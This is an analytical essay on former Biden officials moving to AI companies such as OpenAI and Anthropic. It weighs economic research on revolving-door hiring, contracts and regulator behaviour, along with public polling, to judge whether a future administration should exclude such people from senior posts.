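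Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI saw an opportunity in hiring significant officials to strengthen both its relationship with government and its business with agencies. He also thought the move could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. In office, Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems, a change that would help companies like OpenAI. He may have favored the change on its merits, and there is no evidence that he had a job at OpenAI in mind. Even so, his case is closer to the worry that officials will favor future employers than anything Dardari reports about the Biden hires.

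Driscoll's knowledge of how the Army buys technology is useful, as are his contacts abroad, since he traveled around Europe to broker talks on ending the war in Ukraine. But he can't offer access to Hegseth, because he left after the two reportedly clashed over promotions and the scale of modernization. He also has to observe a cooling-off period.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, moved in the opposite direction, from industry to government, but the Trump administration dropped him as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal center that tests AI models. Elizabeth Kelly had led the center's predecessor under Biden before she went to Anthropic. If the administration dropped Burns because he had worked at Anthropic, it applied much the same rule that the Revolving Door Project recommends to the next Democratic president, and the rule kept a researcher out of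 a technical post.

### Access or expertise?

Companies may be making these hires to gain access to whoever governs. If so, they would recruit from the party in power, prefer people on good terms with its leaders, and lose interest in those who fall out of favor. They may instead be hiring for scarce expertise. In that case, they would choose people for what they know, even if the current government dislikes them, and would hire many from the party that just lost power, since those experts are looking for work.

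Anthropic's hiring in 2025 fits the second reading better. It hired former Biden officials just after they lost power, which reportedly irritated the new administration. A company seeking access to Trump would not have chosen them. The Revolving Door Project's explanation, that the company was hedging against a Democratic return to power, would account for the same hires. But a company that was only hedging would have little reason to give a former official a demanding technical or commercial job, and Kelly and Meyer both seem to have real work to do.

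Liddell's appointment looks more like one made for political access. He joined the board while Anthropic was in open conflict with an administration from his own party, when a respected Republican would be of obvious use to the company. But he had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, which would qualify him for the board of a large technology company at any time.

OpenAI's hiring of Mulligan and Baker in 2024 fits both readings, since they had Pentagon contacts as well as defense experience. Dwyer and Schwartz, with their data center jobs, fit the expertise reading better. Recruitment from the intelligence services also mostly fits that reading, because their staff are largely career employees. But the intelligence agencies are also customers, so a recruit's knowledge of what they need is hard to separate from the recruit's contacts there.

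The readings also lead to different predictions. Driscoll knows the Army far better than the other services, and Hegseth is not an ally of his. If OpenAI's Army business grows much faster than its Navy and Air Force business over the next few years, his knowledge or contacts would be a reasonable explanation. If all three grow at the same pace, the military is probably buying because of the product itself.

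## Statistical studies of what employers gain from former officials

OpenAI's record can't show whether it would have won the same work if Katrina Mulligan had stayed at the Pentagon in 2024. Economists who study the revolving door get around this problem by following hundreds or thousands of people and looking for an event that changes only one thing about them. The newest data in the main studies end in 2018, before Anthropic existed, so the results apply to AI companies only by analogy.

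### When a lobbyist's senator leaves office

Lobbyists tend to say that clients pay them for knowing how legislation works, while critics say that clients pay for access to politicians. Conversable Economist's *Why Lobbyists Get Paid* (2012) says both views are probably partly right. Knowledge and access are hard to separate.

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of lobbyists' connections from the value of their expertise. It follows lobbyists who had once worked in a US senator's office and compares their revenue before and after that senator left office. When the senator leaves, the lobbyist loses a former boss in power but still knows as much about health law or Senate procedure. If revenue drops suddenly at that moment, lost skill can't be the reason.

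Revenue dropped by 24%. The fall came at once, it lasted, and it was larger when the senator was more senior. In 2010 the same three economists had put the fall at 20%, or $177,000 a year, in *“Revolving Door” Lobbyists*. Those two figures imply that such a lobbyist brought in about $885,000 a year while the senator served. On that base, the final estimate of 24% would come to about $212,000. (This is money from clients, not the lobbyist's salary.)

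The 24% is the value of everything that depends on one politician being in office, which can include knowledge as well as connections. A former aide knows what a particular senator cares about and how she makes up her mind, and that knowledge loses its value when she leaves. Clients may have been paying for it as much as for the friendship. Some of the remaining 76% also comes from contacts rather than skill, because a lobbyist whose senator retires still knows other senators and their staff.

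The economists also have no direct evidence of a "payback" to clients, as Draca (2012) concedes in *The revolving door*. He thinks clients wouldn't be so eager to hire former officials unless they believed it would bring favorable legislation. That is reasonable, but their belief could be wrong.

Biden left office on 20 January 2025, which for most political appointees on the Revolving Door Project's list was the equivalent of a senator's departure. If the study's result applies to them, their access lost much of its value that day, and Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly only afterwards. Benjamin Merkel, a former aide to Senator Patty Murray who now lobbies for Anthropic, is the closest match to the people in the study. By the same logic, his value to the company would fall when Murray leaves the Senate.

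Draca adds that an aide who wants to profit from a connection should leave while the old boss is still in office. The four at OpenAI did, though nothing suggests that this was their reason.

### Whom lobbyists know and what they know

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi studied the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 people between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign, and as a specialist if the lobbyist worked on a narrow range of issues.

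One study found that lobbyists follow the politicians they are connected to from issue to issue. When a member of Congress moves from a health committee to a defense committee, for example, lobbyists connected to that member become more likely to work on defense. The overlap between a lobbyist's issues and a politician's new ones was 17% to 77% higher for connected pairs, depending on the comparison. A lobbyist whom clients valued only for expertise in health care would have little reason to start working on defense because a connected politician had.

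But they also found signs that expertise matters. Politicians mostly deal with lobbyists from their own party, but only 17% of the nonspecialists connected to a typical politician came from the other party, compared with about 26% of the specialists. A desire for information would explain why politicians cross party lines more often for experts, while trading favors alone would not obviously do so.

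The fees suggest that connections are scarcer than expertise. Other things being equal, a lobbying report cost clients 8 to 10% more if someone on the team had a relevant connection, and 3 to 5% more if someone was a relevant specialist. The average report was worth $63,200, so a connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300. Lobbyists typically worked on at least 23 reports a year, which puts a connection's annual value above $116,000. When Bertrand and colleagues tracked individual lobbyists as they moved between teams, the premium for expertise disappeared, but lobbyists with many connections still commanded 6 to 10% more.

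Experience in the White House was worth more than any other political background they measured, including having been a member of Congress. It raised an individual lobbyist's value by 12 to 15%, even after they controlled for connections. This result applies most closely to the people on the tracker, many of whom worked in Biden's White House. But it doesn't separate contacts from expertise, because they measured only connections to members of Congress. A former White House aide might command a high price for knowing current officials or for knowing how presidents make decisions.

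Lobbyists' fees also rise and fall with elections. In the first year of George W. Bush's second term, when Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, Republican lobbyists brought in up to 30% more than Democratic ones. A similar discount on Biden's former staff in 2025 would have made it cheaper for companies to prepare for a Democratic return to power in 2029 by hiring them early. But the salaries AI companies pay former officials aren't public.

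Two features of the study limit how far it applies here. The median campaign donation was $500, and Bertrand and colleagues have to assume that so small a donation marks a real relationship. The large premiums make this fairly plausible, since anyone can spend $500. The fee comparisons also cover only lobbyists at outside firms, whereas nearly everyone Dardari names works directly for an AI company.

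### Share prices when officials change jobs

Evidence on the executive branch is closer to Dardari's case than evidence on Congress. In *The Value of the Revolving Door*, Luechinger and Moser (2012) studied all 383 people who held or were nominated for a Senate-confirmed Defense Department post under the presidents from George H. W. Bush to Obama. They identified the days when a publicly traded company announced that it had hired one of these people, or when the government announced that it was appointing someone from the company. They then measured the company's abnormal return, which is how far its share price moved beyond what the wider stock market's movement that day would predict.

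There were 85 announcements of each type. Companies that hired a former official gained 0.79% on the day and 1.05% over two days, though these results were statistically weaker than those for appointments to government. Gains tended to be larger when the official joined the board or had served a Democratic president. Placebo announcements produced no gain.

For a company worth $10 billion, a rise of 0.79% is $79 million, far more than any official's salary. Investors may expect that much value from one person, or they may infer something about the company from the hire, such as that it is about to pursue defense contracts. Luechinger and Moser favor the first explanation. They cite work on corporate boards by Goldman, Rocholl and So, who found that comparable nominees without political connections brought no such gains to the same companies. This finding supports the first explanation but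 doesn't exclude the second, because investors wouldn't learn of any plans for government business from an ordinary nomination.

Studies of single officials have produced different results. Fisman and colleagues, whose work Luechinger and Moser review, found that share prices of companies connected to Vice President Dick Cheney didn't move noticeably on important news about him, including his health. Acemoglu and colleagues found that shares in companies with ties to Timothy Geithner rose strongly when Obama chose him as Treasury secretary in November 2008.

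The financial crisis may help explain the difference. As Treasury secretary, Geithner was about to make huge decisions quickly and with few settled rules, which is when knowing him would matter most. AI policy in 2026 is somewhat similar. The Commerce Department, for example, suddenly imposed export controls on Anthropic. If officials' discretion explains the Geithner result, connections may be worth more to AI companies than the average study suggests.

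Luechinger and Moser (2020) also found positive abnormal returns for companies that hired former European Union commissioners, in a study covering 29 years.

Share prices measure what investors expect, so a price rise doesn't show that the company later gained anything. The method also doesn't work for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two biggest employers on the tracker, because neither had publicly traded shares when it made its hires in 2024 and 2025. Meta's shares were publicly traded, but a new public policy director is unlikely to move the share price of a company that size.

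### Contracts after companies hire former officials

In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) matched career histories for 420,153 people in top corporate posts at 12,869 companies between 2000 and 2018 to federal contract records from 187 agencies.

Their data provide one of the comparisons that the tracker lacks. In an average year, 51.8% of companies had at least one person near the top who had worked in the executive branch, and 17.8% had someone who had joined within two years of leaving an agency. The Defense Department was the most common source of these recent leavers, followed by the Federal Reserve, the Executive Office of the President and the State Department. The information industry, which includes software publishers, was close to average, at 18.9%. It is therefore quite ordinary for a company to have a former defense official near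 the top, but these averages don't show whether 22 former officials from one administration is an ordinary number.

Emery and Faccio measured the effect on contracts by comparing each company's dealings with an agency before and after the company hired someone from there. They controlled for anything that affected the whole company that year and anything that changed the agency's business with the whole industry. On average, a company had a 2.75% chance of winning a contract in a given year from an agency that bought from its industry. After the company hired someone who had recently left the agency, that chance rose by 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 74 to 87%. The chance did not rise when the hire had left the agency more than two years earlier (the median was 14 years).

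Emery and Faccio call this support for the "knowledge" hypothesis, but they count personal connections as knowledge, so the result doesn't show whether the company gained from expertise or from access. They contrast this hypothesis with a quid pro quo, in which an official does the company a favor in return for a job. The notorious example is Darleen Druyun, an Air Force procurement official who went to prison after inflating the price of a $23.5 billion aircraft lease from Boeing, her future employer.

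A quid pro quo should show up as extra contracts before the hire, and companies were 75% more likely than usual to win a contract from an agency in the year before they hired from it. But when Emery and Faccio compared these companies with similar ones that hadn't hired any recently departed officials, the increase before the hire shrank and was no longer statistically significant, while the increase after the hire remained.

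They also looked separately at presidential appointees who moved to companies in the year after a presidential election. These appointees had the most power to do favors and knew they might soon need work, yet their future employers didn't win more contracts before hiring them. The employers didn't win measurably more afterwards either, though these estimates are much less precise than those for other hires. Many of the people on the tracker are political appointees who left around an election, so they most resemble this group, but the study's results for it are the least informative.

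The main weakness of the contract results, which also affects OpenAI's record, is that a company's decision to enter a market could lead to both the hires and the contracts. Emery and Faccio can rule out general growth as the explanation, but not a plan to seek business from one agency, and they conclude that companies tend to hire from an agency when they expect more business with it. They also found no significant fall in contracts after former officials left the companies, though some fall might be expected if those officials had personally brought in the business.

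Their most worrying finding for taxpayers is that a contract's price was more likely to be raised later if the company had someone who had recently left government near the top when it signed. Among more than ten million contracts, about 1.16% later had their price revised upward. Having such a person added another 1.24 percentage points, more than doubling the risk. The increases were also 24% larger than the average increase, which was 206% of the contract's original value. For a $1 million contract, that would mean about $2.56 million in increases instead of $2.06 million.

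The extra costs appeared mainly in simpler, fixed-price contracts, where unforeseen complications are a weaker excuse. This makes it less likely that costs rose only because companies hire former officials to manage complicated projects, which often run over budget. Even if the former officials won their employers the work entirely on merit, the government seems to have paid more for it afterwards.

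Emery and Faccio also review research with less one-sided results. Cen and colleagues found that companies employing former executive branch officials won tariff exemptions disproportionately often, which could reflect influence or just better applications. Shive and Forster found that financial companies took fewer risks after appointing a former financial regulator, partly because they managed risk better. Anthropic might say it wants similar help from someone who used to work on AI safety in government, and better risk management would benefit the public as well as the employer.

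### Two theories of conduct in office

Another worry is that officials favor prospective employers while still in government. Economists have two opposing theories about this. One is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. The other is that companies want to hire people who have mastered the rules, so ambitious officials enforce them vigorously to show their skill.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Movement out of the SEC is common. Between 2001 and 2010, over 400 former employees filed statements that they intended to represent someone before it, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023).

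deHaan and colleagues traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers judged toughness by three outcomes: how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside its case, and whether it charged the chief executive personally.

The lawyers who left for law firms were, if anything, tougher, and they won more money in cases with monetary damages. The pattern was clearest for those who joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC, which have the most to gain from a friendly official. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this specialization, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

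However, lawyers who later joined specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they had worked at the SEC's Washington office, close to its senior officials, or if they went to firms with many former SEC employees. In these cases, contacts may have been worth more to the new employer than a reputation for toughness. These exceptions deserve some weight because the former Biden officials resemble the Washington lawyers more than SEC lawyers in regional offices.

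The study also covers only cases the SEC filed. It would miss a lawyer who did a future employer a favor by dropping an investigation, because the SEC doesn't release data on investigations that never led to charges. deHaan and colleagues tried to check for this indirectly, using cases with so much press coverage that the SEC could hardly drop them, and found nothing suspicious. Michael Smallberg of POGO accepted the findings, but told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that no single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency. POGO argued in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that subtle effects may escape this kind of analysis. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on whether SEC staff moves weaken enforcement inconclusive.

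The best evidence for favoritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann examined just over a million patent applications and the examiners who decided them. Many examiners leave for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file applications for inventors, so Tabakovic and Wollmann could check whether examiners had treated their future employers' applications differently from others.

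Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from comparing each examiner's decisions across firms, so it can't be explained only by firms hiring generous examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical group, so examiners can't simply choose easy applications from firms they favor.

An innocent explanation remains possible. An examiner might happen to admire one firm's work, approve more of it, and then want a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several further tests against this:

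- Examiners were also more generous to firms that didn't hire them but were in the same ZIP code as the one that did, by 6.2 to 11%.
- The favoritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring a lot of examiners and weaker in recessions.
- Examiners who later left favored firms near their old universities, where they were likelier to end up working. Examiners who stayed did not.

Patents that examiners granted to their future employers were also worse by a common measure of quality, later receiving 21 to 27% fewer citations from other patents. Together, these findings are hard to explain without some favoritism, though it needn't involve any deal. The same pattern would appear if examiners merely avoided annoying likely employers.

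The SEC and patent results are compatible, because one official could be tough in general and lenient toward a likely future employer. An SEC lawyer who wins a tough case against a company impresses the law firms that might be hired to defend other companies, so general toughness can help a career. A patent examiner decides on applications submitted by the future employer, usually with little supervision, so leniency toward that firm can help too.

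Kempf's study of 245 credit rating analysts at Moody's, which Emery and Faccio also review, found that banks generally preferred to hire the more accurate analysts, but that an analyst who had been lenient toward a particular bank was more likely to get a job there.

Writing general rules is closer to AI policy work than handling patents or lawsuits is. Emery and Faccio cite a study by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, which found that agency employees who later moved to the private sector issued fewer regulations than colleagues who stayed, and that their regulations cost less to comply with. This is consistent with the worry that the prospect of future jobs influences officials. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that people who are skeptical of regulation write less of it and are happier to work in business.

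### Officials who come from industry

Dardari's recommendation is about people who return to government from AI companies. The evidence on moves from industry into government is thinner, and it conflicts. According to Emery and Faccio's summary, Gormley (1979) found that decisions in the industry's favor became more likely when people moved from broadcasting to the Federal Communications Commission. Cohen (1986) followed commissioners both into and out of the agency and found that an industry background did little to explain their votes.

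deHaan and colleagues had a smaller set of data on SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms. They found no systematic difference between the results these lawyers got and the results of their colleagues. This is mildly reassuring, but an SEC trial lawyer isn't choosing policy, and a law firm isn't quite the industry that the SEC regulates.

Investors, however, do expect companies to benefit when their people go into government. In Luechinger and Moser's study, a company's shares gained 0.82% on the day the government announced that it was appointing someone from the company to a senior Pentagon job. The gain was larger for top posts and for people who had sat on the company's board. Luechinger and Moser consider moves into government more troubling than moves out of it, because an appointee can use the office to act for a former employer.

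One cited example is James Roche, a Northrop Grumman executive who became Air Force secretary and had the final say in choosing who would build the F-35 fighter. Northrop Grumman was a main partner in the winning team. This helps explain why shareholders like such appointments, though it doesn't show that Roche chose badly.

They also mention William Lynn, who worked at the Pentagon under Clinton, became an executive at the defense contractor Raytheon, and returned as Obama's deputy defense secretary. The Revolving Door Project expects people on its list to follow the same path. Commenting on Lynn's nomination, a defense analyst said that officials without industry experience lack critical insight, but that industry experience inevitably affects an official's judgment.

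None of these studies compares returning officials like Lynn with industry appointees who had never served in government, so they don't show whether someone who spent ten years in public service and two at OpenAI would behave more like a civil servant or a career executive.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

The table sets the conditions in these studies beside what is known about the former Biden officials.

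| Condition in the studies | Former Biden officials at AI companies |
|---|---|
| The person works as a lobbyist | Seldom; Merkel is one of the exceptions |
| The person's old boss still holds office | Mostly no since January 2025, apart from ties to Congress |
| The person holds a top corporate post | Seldom; General Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board qualifies |
| The person joined within two years of leaving government | Yes for everyone on the list who left with Biden |
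| The old agency buys the company's product | Yes for the Defense Department; much less so for Meta's hires |
| The official had ruled on the company's own cases | No known example |

The contract study fits these hires best because they are recent and the Pentagon buys AI. It would fit better if more of them held top jobs. Someone who negotiates agreements two levels below the chief executive may have less influence than a board member, or more because the work is closer to the customer, and Emery and Faccio's data don't show which.

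Their work on regulation applies less well to AI companies. They found that companies hired between 10 and 29% more people from an agency around the time its rules for them became noticeably stricter. But software publishing was among the ten least regulated industries in their data, with about 276 legal restrictions in federal regulations, compared with more than 70,000 for makers of pesticides and fertilizers. AI developers have been hiring mostly ahead of regulation. They may want people who can shape future rules or tell them what rules to expect.

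The patent study is the hardest to apply to AI hiring because its results depend on thousands of small decisions that individual examiners made about identifiable firms, and AI companies needed no comparable federal approval under Biden. Kelly's role was the closest to an examiner's, but the federal testing center she led could not license or block a model. If Congress creates a regulator with that power, its staff will face the same temptation as patent examiners, and researchers will be able to study their decisions in the same way.

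## Should a future administration hire them back?

In the Revolving Door Project's newsletter, Dardari writes that a future Democratic administration must not "be staffed with high-level revolvers from AI industry firms", especially in jobs that deal with AI policy or purchasing. Dardari later mentions the "upper echelons" of government, so the recommendation concerns only senior posts. It doesn't stop anyone from leaving government to join OpenAI. It also doesn't cover people from banks or oil companies, though the group has long opposed many of those appointments too.

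The recommendation is broad in other ways. The word "especially" implies that it extends to senior jobs unrelated to AI. For example, Morgan Dwyer, who works on OpenAI's data centers, couldn't run a construction program at the Transportation Department. Dardari sets no time limit, so it's unclear whether someone who left Anthropic in 2027 to teach would be acceptable in 2029.

No company, listed official, Democratic politician or commentator appears to have replied in public to the tracker or the newsletter. A small group's newsletter is easy to ignore, so their silence doesn't mean they concede the argument. The group has kept up its campaign. In October 2026, Clarke (2026), in *Democrats Shouldn’t Let Jay Carney Bring Back The Obama-Era Tech Friendship*, warned the party against reconciling with Silicon Valley. Two weeks later, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 54 Senate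 seats and about 255 House seats, according to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*.

### Loyalty, shares and the next job

Hauser worries that people lose their distance from a place where they have worked. Public Citizen's *Biden Must Halt Big Tech from Revolving Into Government*, a memo to Biden before he took office, makes the harsher charge that former industry people in government keep serving their old employers and clients. Its example is Sally Donnelly, a former consultant for Amazon's cloud business who became a top aide to Trump's first defense secretary, James Mattis, in January 2017. According to Public Citizen, she organized a private dinner for Mattis, Jeff Bezos and a top Amazon sales executive while the Pentagon was finalizing a $10 billion cloud contract. Microsoft won that contract in 2019, so the dinner is better evidence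 that Amazon had access to Mattis than that the access helped the company.

A person's last employer is a crude measure of loyalty. Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker spent many years working for Democrats before joining OpenAI, and not all of the company's staff share its president's politics. There is little research on how people who used to work in industry behave in office, and its findings are mixed.

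Financial interests are easier to identify. According to the Institute for Law & AI, many AI experts hold stock options or similar interests in their employers. An official who kept them could profit from lenient decisions. But conflict-of-interest law already covers such holdings, so the risk is mainly a reason to enforce that law strictly.

The prospect of a future job is harder to deal with. The American Prospect asked why the hedge fund D.E. Shaw, which invests by formula, would pay Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as a consultant. It guessed that Sullivan might be very senior in the next Democratic administration. Before Larry Summers joined Obama's White House, the same fund had paid him $5.2 million for about one day of work a week. By this reasoning, a company can pay someone well before they return to government, and the official will know that such jobs are available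 afterwards.

But almost any official can hope for such a job. The patent examiners in Tabakovic and Wollmann's study favored firms that later hired them, and a professor appointed in Baker's place could also hope to work for OpenAI one day. Former AI staff have shown they are willing to take these jobs, which may make them somewhat riskier to hire. But restrictions on what officials do after leaving would address the problem more directly, because they would also cover the professor.

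### A narrow circle of advisers

Dardari doesn't want "Silicon Valley Democrats" to set the terms of AI policy. If most of the people writing that policy have worked for the same few companies, they may agree too readily on questions that divide the public, such as whether to build more data centers.

The Obama administration offers a precedent. During the 2020 campaign, Washington Monthly wrote that 55 former Google employees had taken powerful jobs in that administration between 2008 and 2016, while 197 of its officials had gone to Google. That makes the 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI look less unusual, although the Google count covers eight years and doesn't use the tracker's test of seniority.

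Excluding former officials who went to work in the AI industry would also narrow the range of views in an administration. Their employers disagree about how much power government should have over new models, and some of the former officials may disagree with their own employers. A president can widen that range without excluding anyone by appointing people with other backgrounds, such as union officials and state regulators.

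Others are already trying to shape the Democratic Party's policy before it chooses a candidate. In July 2026, alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations launched the American Innovation Policy Forum to define a center-left view of AI ahead of the 2028 election. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* reports that former senior officials from the White House and regulatory agencies will sit on its advisory council. Its fellows were to start briefing lawmakers in the fall, after listening sessions around the country.

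Alex Roark, the founder, was an official at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden. He gave the example of a huge data center that developers proposed in Utah in the same month that the governor was asking residents to save water, which is close to Dardari's own concern about Newton County. The forum still consists of people from the last two Democratic administrations, so it does little to bring in new people. Its funding and the council members' current jobs will matter more than Roark's old post, since companies could also influence the party through a body like this.

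### Public distrust

The Revolving Door Project has long argued that its approach would be popular. Before the 2020 election, it wrote that leaving industry executives, lawyers and lobbyists out of an administration would be among the most popular choices of any recent president.

Recent polls show that Americans distrust the AI industry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development. In October, the University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 people for *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) and found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 68% of Republicans. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing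 too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults think the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

None of these findings is about hiring former AI company staff, and people can want stricter rules without wanting to keep those staff out of office. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a more relevant question, which asked respondents to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside both government and the industry were picked by 48%, and AI companies by only 21%. A former Biden official at OpenAI would not fit that description of an independent expert, having worked in both. But a third of respondents included a new federal agency, and former officials could be candidates to run it.

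Americans also distrust the government. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67% lacked confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, while 59% lacked confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In the California survey, by contrast, more people completely distrusted big technology companies on data centers (71%) than completely distrusted the national government (59%).

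Much of the distrust of government seems to depend on who is president. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. A new Democratic president might restore some Democrats' confidence no matter who ran AI policy.

The electoral benefit of a hiring rule is also uncertain. Only 21% of people in Navigator's poll put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living, though AI's share had tripled since December 2025. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that opinions of AI were almost evenly split, at 46% favorable and 45% unfavorable, and that many people either trusted neither party on the issue or weren't sure which to trust.

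### Deterring future moves

A clear rule could also influence officials who haven't yet chosen a job. If joining an AI company meant giving up the chance of a senior post in the next Democratic administration, some would go elsewhere. The companies would then have fewer former officials to choose from, regardless of how those officials would have acted back in government.

The threat of exclusion would work best on officials who most want to return to public service, who are presumably among those a president would most like to have back. Officials who plan to stay in industry would lose nothing. The threat would also work only if officials believed it, and while a leading presidential candidate could make it credible, the Revolving Door Project can't do so by itself. It comes too late to deter the 100 or so people already on the tracker, so excluding them would mainly warn others.

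### The shortage of experts

The best argument against exclusion is that the government has few people who understand AI and has been losing them. A Lawfare article on the damage from the planned firings of 2025 cites a national commission's 2021 warning of an "alarming talent deficit". Nearly 378,000 federal employees left in 2025 and agencies hired only about 127,000, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the Trump administration pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications staff. The IRS alone lost about 40% of its IT staff.

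The losses have reached the small group of people who handle the most advanced AI. Chris Fall became director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in April 2026, after the administration pushed out Collin Burns over his ties to Anthropic. Fall resigned within about three months. MeriTalk reported that the head of the center's parent agency would run it as acting director. Axios described the planned departure of Thomas Lind, a senior adviser to the national cyber director, as a further loss of technical expertise.

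The shortage matters in procurement, where Dardari most wants the rule to apply. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some officials said they had trouble understanding AI costs and finding technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate contractors' proposals. An agency that can't judge a bid has to rely heavily on what the bidder tells it. Keeping out people who know how the companies build and price their products could make the government more dependent on those companies.

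The Institute for Law & AI studied how the government could bring in experts during an AI emergency. It found that most people with the relevant security skills work outside government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, while federal teams are small and overextended.

But these reports are mainly about data scientists, engineers and security researchers, while most of the people Dardari names made their careers in policy and management. The recommendation concerns senior posts, so an agency could still hire an OpenAI engineer at a lower level to help evaluate bids. The shortage is a much better reason to hire that engineer than to make Baker the president's chief adviser on AI.

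Some senior jobs need experience in both government and industry. If Congress gave the federal AI testing center power to block models, its director would need to know how government tests work and how a developer might get around them. Elizabeth Kelly has worked in both, so she would be unusually well qualified. But she would also decide whether her former employer and its competitors could release their products. A president could reasonably give more weight to either fact.

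### Judging people by their employer

A rule based on the employer would treat people who do very different work the same way. At Anthropic, for example, Benjamin Merkel lobbies Congress and James Baker analyzes AI's effects on institutions, and the rule would exclude both. The problem is more one of accuracy, since you can tell little from the employer alone about what a person did or would do next. Nobody is entitled to a political appointment, so the rule isn't unfair in the way that firing a civil servant for a past job would be.

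Some of the former officials may have gone to AI companies to make the technology safer or more useful to the public. Kelly's work on beneficial deployments and Steven Schram's on child safety would fit that, though job titles don't prove motives. But good motives would not remove the conflict of interest. Someone who joined Anthropic because they agreed with its ideas about regulation would probably bring those ideas back to government, and Anthropic would benefit even if that person never thought about its profits.

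The Revolving Door Project argues that officials pushed out under Trump could have found "non-AI and non-government relations jobs". That is surely right for general policy specialists, whom law firms, consultancies and universities regularly hire. It applies even more strongly to the four people Dardari names at OpenAI, who left government before Trump's cuts.

The Revolving Door Project's argument is less convincing for specialists in AI safety. Federal employment was shrinking in 2025, and at the end of September 2026 the testing center's teams for assessing advanced models and managing partnerships were "not hiring at this time", according to NIST (2026). But the Institute for Law & AI lists many other places where these specialists work, including universities, the research organization RAND and the nonprofit Redwood Research. The list supports the Revolving Door Project's argument,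 although it doesn't show how many vacancies these employers had. The group also mentioned jobs outside AI, but an AI specialist could reasonably object to having to change fields to remain eligible for government work.

### Outside-funded experts in Biden's White House

Universities and nonprofits may have ties to AI companies too, and this caused a dispute over how Biden's White House recruited experts. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, who held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks.

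Both men had worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Matheny was the founding director. Between 2019 and 2021 the center received $97 million, nearly all of its funding, from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. In government, Buchanan helped design the limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

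Critics had been raising this kind of concern since at least October 2023, when Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune about "the commercial motives shaping our regulations". In 2024, Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside" through such experts, and named Moskovitz. Tim Stretton of POGO argued more narrowly that fellows in a similar program in Congress shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests.

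Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He said he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Congress passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

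The record supports him on some points. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for his work in the White House. He had already helped create the export controls when Anthropic asked in 2025 that they be kept. As the Washington Examiner acknowledges, donors often choose people who already agree with them.

A weaker version of the charge still holds. Wealthy donors can influence policy by funding the think tanks that governments recruit from, even if they never tell anyone what to write. Moskovitz seems to have recognized the appearance of a conflict, since in 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

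The Revolving Door Project's rule wouldn't have kept Buchanan out of government in 2021, when he came from a university. It might well keep him out in 2029 because he has since advised Anthropic, even if his views on chip exports haven't changed.

### Narrower alternatives

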